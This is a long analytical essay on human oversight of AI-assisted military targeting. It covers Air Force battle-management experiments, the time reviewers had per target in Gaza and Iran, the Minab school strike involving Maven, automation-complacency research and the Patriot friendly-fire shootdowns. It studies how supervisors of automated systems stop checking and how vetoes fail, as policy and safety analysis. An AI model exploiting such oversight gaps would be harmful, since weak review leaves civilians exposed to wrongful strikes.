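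Claude added that some of the software's plans would not have worked. For example, he said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software could fail to account for cloud when matching a target with a weapon that relies on an infrared sensor. An officer can easily miss this kind of error, because the plan looks sensible to anyone who doesn't know both the weather and the weapon's limits.

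In DASH 3, in September 2025, the software had to write whole courses of action, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that it did so in under a minute and that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid". People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met that standard.

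The comparison is uneven because it sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. Ohlund listed further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organizers deliberately put the participants under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship. One relatively junior participant had no experience with electronic warfare. Both the people and the software received about 20 pages of briefing material, but the company behind the best tool had cleaned up the data and reworked the text so that its software could use them. The simulation didn't fully include weather, and staff introduced problems such as closed airfields by hand, so the software may have had little chance to repeat the mistake about cloud.

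Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. The 97 per cent figure is good evidence that software can write workable plans quickly from well-prepared data, but weak evidence that it plans twice as well as an experienced staff working on familiar problems.

The Air Force has since linked the three tasks in a larger experiment called MASH, held in May 2026 (Henley, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). One tool recommended possible actions against a target, another ranked the weapons or other means for each action, and a third built a full plan around each match. One captain said his team could complete five or six taskings in the time one had taken a week earlier. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the data analysis was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine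 multiple AI tools*).

Linking the tools in this way can compound omissions. If the first tool doesn't list an action, the second never finds a weapon for it and the third never builds a plan around it. If each tool keeps the best choice 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the best overall plan will reach the commander only about 73 per cent of the time.

Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, the official account from Air Combat Command, reports that another DASH followed in July 2026 but gives no figures for speed or workable plans. It quotes Ohlund as saying that the experiments are moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. For such problems, a plan's rank depends heavily on how the software weighs one goal against another, as it did with the truck.

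### What does "97 per cent viable" leave out?

The 97 per cent is the share of the best tool's plans that would work. It doesn't measure how often those plans included the best one available. In the 40-plan example, three workable but mediocre plans would score 100 per cent even if the best plan were among the 37 the commander never saw.

Breaking Defense reports that the Air Force evaluated the plans, but Henley doesn't name the judges, explain their criteria or give the number of plans. At MASH, the airmen and Space Force personnel who used the tools also served as expert evaluators. They could spot practical faults, but they had helped shape the tools they were judging.

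Most importantly, the figure describes the software's plans, not the officers' choices. The official accounts don't report how often officers rejected every option, added one of their own or chose a plan other than the first. The Air Force may have some of this information, since the U.S. Department of War says researchers collected data at DASH 2 on operators' performance, workload and teamwork with the software. A simple trial could test for anchoring by showing two groups of officers the same plans in different orders. Another could leave the best plan off the list and count how many officers think of it themselves.

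One participant's comments hint at what such trials might find. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen told Henley that some of the software's plans were "about 80% solutions" and made "a good foundation". So at least some officers seem to have treated the plans as drafts to improve. But a draft also anchors the person improving it, who may never ask whether a completely different plan would be better. Nguyen, who began as a sceptic, said her trust in the system grew during the experiment.

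DefenseScoop reported that officers at DASH 2 also became more confident when the software gave reasons for its rankings. Their confidence alone doesn't show whether the reasons helped them catch bad plans or made bad plans more persuasive.

Generating more plans can give the ranking more influence over the choice. Two companies at DASH 2 each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer would have to read 100 a minute to get through them all in that hour. In practice the officer reads the top of the list, so the software's ranking determines which of the 300 the officer sees.

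In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund says that with a human "on the loop", the computer does the recommending, "triaging, prioritizing and sequencing", and the human makes some final decisions. In the usual sense of the terms, though, a person who must approve each action is still in the loop. The Air Force can therefore keep its promise that a human will always make the final decision, even if software largely determines what that person considers.

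### Would a staff without AI consider more options?

Staffs working by hand narrow the options too, and their fixed lists shaped commanders' choices before AI arrived. The people in Claude's comparison produced three plans in 16 minutes, and at DASH 3 more than half of the human plans were unworkable. E-International Relations notes that US Army and Marine Corps staffs also prepare courses of action in advance for important decisions they expect a commander to make. They set these out in a kind of spreadsheet, which some scholars of command have warned can make decisions inflexible.

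Habit narrows the options as well. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs a sensor to investigate something, he automatically thinks of the RC-135, a reconnaissance aircraft. A satellite might do the job without putting an aircrew in danger. For him, the point of the software was to suggest means that "you wouldn't have otherwise thought of". Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, similarly says in Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools* that AI lets battle managers "consider more options faster". The DASH figures clearly support the claim that software generates more options, but the published results don't show whether officers consider more of them.

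Some civilian evidence suggests that a shorter list can improve decisions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a game about containing wildfires. Players who chose from a set of actions that an AI system had narrowed at each step did about 30 per cent better than people who played alone. They also did more than 2 per cent better than the AI playing by itself, even though the AI was much better than unaided people, so the players were adding something useful when they chose within the narrowed set.

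That result counts against any general claim that narrowing options damages judgment. But it comes from a game with a clear score, and the researchers used an algorithm to find how much freedom to leave the players. Such tuning needs repeated, reliable feedback on which choices worked. A headquarters at war gets few comparable cases and may never learn what would have happened under a plan it did not choose.

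People also find it harder to check an option from outside their experience. Mucheberger said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' weapons and sensors. If the software suggests a satellite, it widens his choice, but he may not notice when the satellite is wrong for the job. He would have to rely on the ranking most for the options he would never have considered without the software.

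## How much time did people have to judge AI-proposed targets in Gaza and Iran?

Neither the Israeli nor the US military appears to have published how long its people spent on each AI-proposed target in Gaza or Iran. The figure usually quoted for Gaza, about 20 seconds, comes from an anonymous officer, and the Israeli military rejects the account that included it. The figure for Iran, 86 seconds, comes from dividing 24 hours by 1,000 strikes.

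### Dividing the day by the targets

Three numbers determine how long reviewers have for each recommendation on average:

average review time = reviewers × working minutes per reviewer ÷ recommendations

Twenty reviewers on 12-hour shifts have 14,400 working minutes a day between them (20 × 720).

| Recommendations in a day | Average time for each |
|---|---|
| 100 | 144 minutes |
| 1,000 | 14.4 minutes |
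| 10,000 | 1.44 minutes (86 seconds) |

Software that proposes targets mostly changes the number of recommendations. If that number rises from 1,000 to 10,000, the headquarters needs 200 reviewers instead of 20 to keep the average review at 14.4 minutes. But the software may also gather on one screen the pictures and reports that reviewers used to get by telephone. Reviewers could then do more checking in 15 minutes than they previously did in an hour.

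The average also doesn't show that some targets are much harder to judge than others. If 900 of the 1,000 recommendations are simple and take five minutes each, the reviewers have 99 minutes for each of the other 100. Dividing the time this way is sensible if they can tell in advance which cases are hard, but a school that a database lists as a barracks looks like an easy case.

An opinion article in War on the Rocks describes a hard targeting decision. Forces have found an enemy commander near a site of great cultural importance, and he is secretly discussing a ceasefire. Under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser advises on whether forces could lawfully strike him, and a policy adviser advises on whether they should. The policy adviser has no fixed rule to follow and has to judge how the strike would affect the talks and public support.

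If two people must examine every recommendation separately, each person has 7.2 minutes for it instead of 14.4. Recommendations also tend to arrive in bursts. If half of the day's 1,000 come in within two hours and all twenty reviewers are on duty, they have 4.8 minutes for each. Reviewers can let some recommendations wait, but a mobile launcher may have left by then.

The person who gives final approval has the least time. A commander who must personally approve 1,000 targets in a 12-hour shift has 43 seconds for each, however long analysts and lawyers spent on them earlier. Whether that is enough depends on what the commander is supposed to check at that stage.

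These figures all measure the time available to reviewers, who might not use it. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) quotes a standard that Peter Asaro proposed in 2012, under which the people who verify targets must "be allowed sufficient time" to deliberate. They must also have suitable training and good information, and must answer for the result. The standard does not set a number of minutes, and no single number would suit both a tank in a field and a man in a block of flats.

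### Did reviewers in Gaza take 20 seconds?

Israel has used two well-known AI decision support systems in Gaza. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender focuses on people. Kahn and colleagues write that the systems are used to generate targeting recommendations and search large databases of suspected combatants.

In April 2024, +972 Magazine published an article on Lavender by the journalist Yuval Abraham, who had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 of them as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man, and getting through dozens a day. The officers also said the army knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten.

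The Israeli military denied this, saying it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

This dispute is partly about words, since software that combines intelligence on suspects for an analyst is a decision support system even if the army calls it a database. The rest is about how analysts reviewed targets in practice. A rule that they must examine each target and one officer's description are not enough to establish how long analysts generally took.

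The length of the list doesn't show how long people spent on each name either, because nobody has published the number of reviewers or the number of days. At 20 seconds a name, the twenty reviewers in the earlier example could get through 43,200 names in one day, more than the whole reported list. Over 37 days, they could spend 14.4 minutes on each of 37,000 names.

In December 2024 the Washington Post published another account of Israel's use of AI in the war. Kahn and colleagues cite it in a footnote and conclude that the early reports of reviewers having only seconds were "likely incorrect". In their reading, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders were willing to accept under their rules of engagement. Their brief judgment rests on one newspaper article, in a paper mainly about West Point cadets, so it carries less weight than a study of the reviewers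 would. It also concerns how much time reviewers had rather than how much they used, and an officer with an hour available can still spend 20 seconds if the only instruction is to check that the target is male.

The threshold a commander sets affects how much time reviewers have for each person. Suppose software scores 100,000 men, 5,000 of whom are fighters, and marks everyone above the threshold. The invented figures below show what happens when the commander lowers it and the same twenty reviewers check the whole list in a day.

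| Threshold | Fighters marked | Others marked | Share of marks that are wrong | Average review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3,000 | 300 | 9% | 4.4 minutes |
| Loose | 4,500 | 4,500 | 50% | 1.6 minutes |

With the loose threshold, the system marks 50% more fighters, but also fifteen times as many people who are not fighters. Reviewers have many more mistakes to catch and about a third as much time for each name. Even if the Post's account is right about the cause, a commander's choice of threshold could have left reviewers with very little time.

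### A thousand targets in a day

In the US and Israeli war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Palantir's Maven Smart System. The most detailed public account of this is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that draws largely on unnamed officials. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs into a single picture for commanders and lets staff coordinate an operation from targeting through to command. In targeting, it comes between the first intelligence and the later stages of human review.

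Accounts differ slightly on how involved language models were. According to The New York Times (2026), Anthropic's model Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. War on the Rocks writes that Maven, running Claude, helped generate and prioritize targets. The two accounts may describe the same work, since a model that identifies points of interest can influence which places become targets without naming one.

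US forces hit more than 1,000 Iranian targets in the first 24 hours of the war. In earlier wars, staff needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, including working out how each target served the aims of the operation. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven condensed much of this work into several minutes. That figure does not include the time a lawyer or commander later spent on any one target.

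War on the Rocks divides 24 hours by 1,000 strikes to get roughly 86 seconds per targeting decision. The figure matches the bottom row of the first table only by coincidence. The calculation assumes that one person makes all the decisions, one at a time, around the clock. Twenty reviewers splitting the targets, each working a 12-hour shift, would have had 14.4 minutes per target.

The calculation also counts only time on the day of the strikes, although planners had chosen the first day's targets beforehand. If the twenty reviewers had spent the previous five days on the list, they would have had an average of 72 minutes per target. If they had needed to pick the 1,000 targets from 5,000 candidates in those five days, the average would have fallen back to 14.4 minutes per candidate. The 86-second figure is a fair measure of how fast the strikes came, but weak evidence of how long people thought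 about them.

Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2024 report by Emelia Probasco, write that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to cut targeting time by a factor of 100. They add that the corps, with 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff.

By the formula, if each group handled 1,000 targets in a day, the larger one would have 24 hours of working time per target and the smaller one 14.4 minutes, a loss of 99 per cent. Much of the lost time may have gone on clerical work that was not worth keeping. But Kahn and colleagues do not report how many of the 2,000 people were judging targets, or how often either group was wrong, so the comparison shows how much work each person got through but not how well they judged.

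When software saves a military staff several hours on target lists, the staff can use that time to check targets or to add more. In this case, the Trump administration made that choice by demanding an overwhelming air assault. Officials involved in the investigation said the order shortened the time for finalizing targets.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed at least 123 children. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead and at least 95 wounded in total.

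The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. Commercial satellite images show walls and entrances separating it from the base, apparently finished by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. One US intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and logged them in a system that was not connected to the main database that informs targeting. That database continued to list the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The New York Times reported that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which paid more attention to Iranian missiles, China and North Korea. This may help explain why nobody corrected the listing.

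Staff entered the site into Maven under its old classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this.

If the officials are right, the staff made an error of omission. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. According to a person familiar with the matter, Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. Some of the staff apparently thought they already had something close to this.

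The officials blamed the strike on an accumulation of smaller failures, including outdated intelligence, hurried planning, overreliance on AI and cuts to the staff who work on protecting civilians. There is no published finding that AI caused the strike. The investigation remains unpublished, and the finding of overreliance is publicly known only from people who asked not to be named.

Some later accounts give the software a larger role. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate, citing public reports of "an AI-targeting platform relying on outdated geospatial data" at Minab. They also cited a report that US forces called off an operation after possible AI-generated falsehoods appeared in intelligence from Special Operations Command Pacific. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the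 material the senators released does not independently establish either failure.

The cuts removed a check that did not depend on Maven. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that a Pentagon programme launched in 2022 called for planners to map where civilians were and analyse the risk to them before an attack, and that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had been routine in recent years but were never compulsory. Current and former officials told Allam that the old policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the past year. Bloomberg, however, reports that it is unclear whether the team's checks would have raised questions about the Minab site.

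More time alone would not have been enough, because a reviewer who spent an hour rereading the old database entry would have found the same wrong classification. A reviewer might have noticed the football pitch after five minutes with a recent satellite picture. Reviewers need time to check a second source, but they have less reason to use it that way if they think the software has already looked for contradictions.

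This target also didn't require haste, because a building doesn't move and the United States chose the date of the attack. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, which is a reason to hit many targets at once but doesn't explain why nobody checked this one against an up-to-date picture beforehand.

In September 2026 a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had not taken every possible step to check what the building was, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission's report, which also covers a strike that killed 22 people in the town of Lamerd, is not binding. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility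 for the attack on the school. As of June, it had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base, according to Airwars.

### What would show that a review was real?

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI has helped to make. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and a university ethics centre. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so none could describe from the inside how Central Command reviews a target.

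The witnesses' doubt is understandable, because an approval button records only that someone with the authority to approve a strike pressed it at a certain time, not what that person had looked at or whether they were in a position to refuse. The question is becoming more pressing because the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine envisions systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them, as The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets* reports.

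The minutes spent on each target would be better evidence of human judgment than a record of approval. A headquarters would have to publish the spread as well as the average, since an average of 14 minutes could mean that reviewers spent two hours on the hard cases or that they left files open while doing something else. The shortest reviews would be the most revealing, because if half of all approvals took under 30 seconds, the reviewers can't have consulted much besides their screens in those cases.

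Rejection rates would also help, because a very low rate can reveal a weak review, but a higher rate proves little until someone finds out which recommendations were right. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, the rate that Abraham's sources gave for Lavender, reviewers who reject only 10 of 1,000 have approved at least 90 mistakes. Reviewers who reject 100 may have caught every mistake, or they may have rejected 100 good recommendations and approved all the bad ones.

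Finding that out depends on counting the strikes that hit the wrong people, because a military cannot calculate how many mistakes its reviewers missed if it does not learn about them. Before the strike on Minab, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had cut several of the Pentagon's teams of civilian harm specialists by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people in all, according to Bloomberg.

The reasons that reviewers log may be the most useful evidence. A good entry would list the sources the reviewer opened, the date of the newest one, and why the reviewer accepted or rejected the target. For Minab, it could have shown whether nobody opened a recent image or somebody opened one and missed the football pitch. The remedy for the first failure is a rule about recent images, and the remedy for the second is better training or more time. After a mistaken American drone strike killed ten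 civilians in Kabul in August 2021, a review reconstructed what the analysts had seen and what they had assumed. War on the Rocks warns that such a reconstruction becomes impossible when nobody can trace how an AI system nominated a target.

Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a bill that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years after it became law. The idea is sound, but the bill would need to define that source carefully. The intelligence database that still listed the Minab school as a Revolutionary Guard facility could count as a non-AI source, and checking the target against it would have confirmed the mistake. The second source would have to be recent and different from the one the software had used.

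No military appears to publish review times, rejection rates or logged reasons for AI-proposed targets. Armed forces have good reason to keep this information secret while they are fighting, because a record of rejected targets could teach an enemy which disguises work. That reason is much weaker for totals released a year later. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) sets out what members should ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. A committee with security clearance could ask for such figures without making them public.

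The Minab investigation is the most likely source of some of this evidence. Officials told Bloomberg in September that it had been nearly complete for several months. In October, advisers to Hegseth were planning to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, and there was no sign of its release by early December. A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon said in October that the investigation was still going on, and the 30 days would not begin while it maintains that position.

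## Why do people stop checking a system that usually works (level 3)?

At level 3, the machine acts by itself within set bounds unless a person stops it. Annett and Giordano expect that person to question the machine less as its record of success grows. Decades of research support this expectation but point to several separate causes. The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003 also show that a crew can check a machine's conclusion and still get the answer wrong.

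Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot and other air defence systems for more than 35 years when he wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017). He explains that supervisors don't control the system directly, and that they learn what it is doing from a computer. This makes the job awkward, because they have to find the machine's mistakes mainly from information that a machine gives them.

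### Watching for something rare

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described much of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. She pointed out that companies automate a job because a machine does it better than a person, and then ask a person to make sure the machine is doing it properly. The paper is an argument based on other people's studies, not an experiment.

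Attention fails first. Bainbridge, citing laboratory research on vigilance, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. More reliable machines make this worse because the supervisor has fewer mistakes to find. Someone who watches 100 actions per shift will see about one mistake every shift if 1 per cent of the actions are wrong, but only about one every ten shifts if 0.1 per cent are.

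Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to monitor the system, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm fails. She added that making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

BABL AI's *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* describes newer systems called AI agents, programs built on language models that can direct sensors, switch between data sources and decide when to ask for human input. If such an agent mistakes an unusual situation for a routine one, it won't alert the supervisor, who may have no other reason to check.

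### When checking looks like a waste of time

A supervisor can also be alert and busy but no longer checking the system, which researchers call complacency. It often begins as a sensible use of time. If each check takes a minute and 1 per cent of actions are wrong, a supervisor who checks every action and spots every mistake spends an average of 100 minutes checking for each mistake found. If 0.1 per cent are wrong, that rises to 1,000 minutes, or almost 17 hours. Most supervisors with other work to do will check less, and nearly every action they let through will turn out fine. But they lose their best way of noticing that mistakes have become more common.

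Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not eliminate it. The review gives little reason to expect that the West Point cadets, who were cautious about AI advice in a short survey, would be as cautious after months of supervising a reliable system.

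Boredom and complacency therefore need opposite remedies. A headquarters could give a bored supervisor more to do, for example by assigning six drones instead of one, but the extra work creates the conditions for complacency.

More checking is not always better. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which people performed worse with a computer's help than without it. They still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload.

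### Losing track, then losing the skill

Supervisors who do notice a fault may not understand it, because they have lost situation awareness, the knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning, and studied how people coped when it failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the program was working.

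Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. A driver who chooses each turn remembers the route better than a passenger who watches the same streets. The loss they report is in speed, which may not matter to a driver who can pull over but matters a great deal to someone with seconds to stop a missile.

Bainbridge had seen a similar need in industrial control rooms, where operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who suddenly has to take over doesn't get that time and must act on very little information.

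Skills fade more slowly. Bainbridge warned that an experienced operator may become inexperienced after a long time monitoring. Operators are also most likely to have to step in when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal running. She worried that the supervisors of her day relied on skills they had learned by doing the work manually, and that later generations would never acquire those skills.

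*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports an Army briefing that found some of the skills Patriot control officers needed to keep track of aircraft "have atrophied". The Army had focused their training on ballistic missiles for 12 years, so automation was not the only cause.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American air defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorize each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, which puts it at level 3.

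Hawley writes that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where the sky is crowded and misidentification is more likely, so the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles because the missiles came in too fast for people to manage each step. The Army was very confident in the system after the war, and it then assigned less experienced crews and gave them less training.

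Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry. The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming directly towards them. They sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The Tornado didn't reply because its transponder had a fault that its own crew didn't know about. The Patriot crew then fired in self-defence.

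Patriot operators see the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen, MIT Technology Review explains. In this case, the computer used very broad criteria that programmers had based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a jet descending to land fit them. The computer also treated the lack of a reply as a sign of a hostile missile, so the crew's query gave them little independent evidence.

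The crew had few other ways to identify the aircraft. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio relay through a nearby battery. They also had no access to the wider picture of aircraft in the area, which the inquiry thought would probably have helped them recognize the Tornado as friendly.

The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory report, puts it at less than ten seconds. Neither explains when the decision time began, so the two figures may measure different intervals. Either way, waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the Army had taught its crews to fire early and trust the system, and they had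 practised on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms.

Commanders responded by having Patriot units keep their launchers on standby, so that somebody could take a second look before a missile was fired. But the units stayed in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. By Hawley's account, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. In automatic mode, that order made the first available launcher fire. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile but picked up a US Navy F/A-18. The missile destroyed the aircraft and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

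Hawley thinks the officer either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The standby rule was supposed to restore human control, but it worked only if the person giving the orders remembered what the machine would do next.

### Were the crews to blame?

US Central Command concluded that the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). For the F/A-18, however, NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that investigators found soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, though the published summary gave no details. An Army board also recommended reprimanding the officer at battalion headquarters for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers this unfair, because the crews did what their training and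 commanders had encouraged.

Too much trust and too little information explain the actions of the crew that shot down the Tornado better than boredom does. After the war, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", but this crew noticed the symbol straight away and queried it. The British summary describes the crew as launching the missile themselves, whereas Hawley blames both shootdowns partly on the automatic mode, so it is unclear whether the crew failed to veto a shot or approved a wrong one.

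The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, put more emphasis on the mismatch between the system and the war. Patriot's largely automatic operation, and the training to trust its software, would suit a heavy missile attack. But in 30 days Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. It engaged all nine missiles, eight successfully and the ninth probably so.

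US units fired on 11 targets, and two of them were friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18 per cent. Measured against all coalition flights, the rate is about one in 20,000, so a crew could watch the system for weeks without seeing a serious mistake. This is the same base-rate problem as at level 1, except that here the machine fires instead of drawing a box.

*Machine Failing* (2024) blames flaws in how the military acquires systems and develops software, and uses Patriot as one of its four cases. Hawley's evidence partly supports this. He reports that Patriot misclassified objects in a series of tests before the war, but later software did not fully fix the problem and training did not cover it. Other people had made many of the decisions that led to the shootdowns before the crews sat down at their screens.

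### What changed afterwards?

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This removed the immediate danger to friendly aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

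The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, which meant changing the software, displays and training. The Army accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight of firing decisions and used scenarios like those of 2003 to teach crews to question its classifications. It also tried moving firing decisions from two people in a van to a larger command post at battalion level.

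After the war, the Army wrote new Patriot software to address many of the problems, and Hawley's team observed a unit as it trained for and took part in a later test. The soldiers completed the training events without reaching the performance goals. During the test, shootdowns of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent", in Hawley's words.

A decade later, Hawley reported that similar incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. Training was not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they were proficient. He had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992 and later helped it respond to the shootdowns, so he is not a neutral observer. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board reached the same view of the crews' training.

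### How can weaker checking go with fewer errors?

Poor supervision can go unnoticed for years if the machine is good enough. In an invented example, a system gets 1 per cent of its 1,000 actions wrong, and its supervisors catch half of the errors. The headquarters then buys a system that is wrong only 0.1 per cent of the time. The supervisors relax and catch only 20 per cent of its errors.

| Situation | Wrong actions per 1,000 | Share caught | Errors that get through |
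|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, normal conditions | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Better system, normal conditions | 1 | 20% | 0.8 |
| Better system, changed conditions | 50 | 20% | 40 |
| Same, with supervisors who stayed alert | 50 | 50% | 25 |

In normal conditions, the change is an obvious success. Errors that get through fall from 5 to 0.8 per 1,000 actions, even though the supervisors catch a smaller share of them. If they had kept catching half, only 0.5 would have got through, so their inattention adds three errors per 10,000 actions. A commander is unlikely to notice that, and one who did might reasonably decide that the supervisors had more useful things to do.

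The enemy may then start moving launchers under the same tarpaulins that farmers use, so that 5 per cent of the system's actions are now wrong. Supervisors who catch 20 per cent of the errors let 40 through per 1,000 actions, while more attentive supervisors who catch half would let 25 through. The gap has grown to 15 errors, although the first group is no less attentive than it was the day before.

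The better system might still be the right choice. If the old system would also be wrong 5 per cent of the time in the new conditions, and its supervisors would still catch half of those errors, the better system lets through fewer errors overall unless the new conditions account for more than about 22 per cent of all actions. But an enemy who discovers what causes the system to fail has a strong incentive to create those conditions more often.

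Supervisors may also start paying more attention once they see mistakes. If they catch 20 per cent of errors and stop the system at the first one they catch, an average of four others will already have got through, which could mean four strikes on farmers' trucks. At a catch rate of 50 per cent, the average falls to one.

Changed conditions are a particular concern with modern AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that developers train these systems rather than program them, and that nobody can reliably predict how they will behave in conditions unlike those they were trained on. After the Tornado was lost, investigators could read Patriot's criteria and conclude that they were too broad, but a trained system may have no written criteria to examine. More generally, according to NASA slides, greater automation helps more when it works and causes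 bigger problems when it fails.

### What is a veto worth?

The right to stop an action is useful only if the supervisor can work out in time that it should be stopped. In the level 3 version of the truck example, an operator watching six drones has 30 seconds to call off an attack. Suppose the operator needs 5 seconds to notice the alert, 10 to find the right drone's picture and 25 to compare the truck with last week's images. That takes 40 seconds, so the attack begins 10 seconds before the operator finishes checking.

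Paying attention helps operators catch only the mistakes they can recognize in the time available. If an operator can recognize only 40 per cent of mistakes within thirty seconds, even perfect concentration won't help them catch more than that, except by guessing. The compulsory reviews that Annett and Giordano call for at this level can prevent a wrong strike only if they happen before it.

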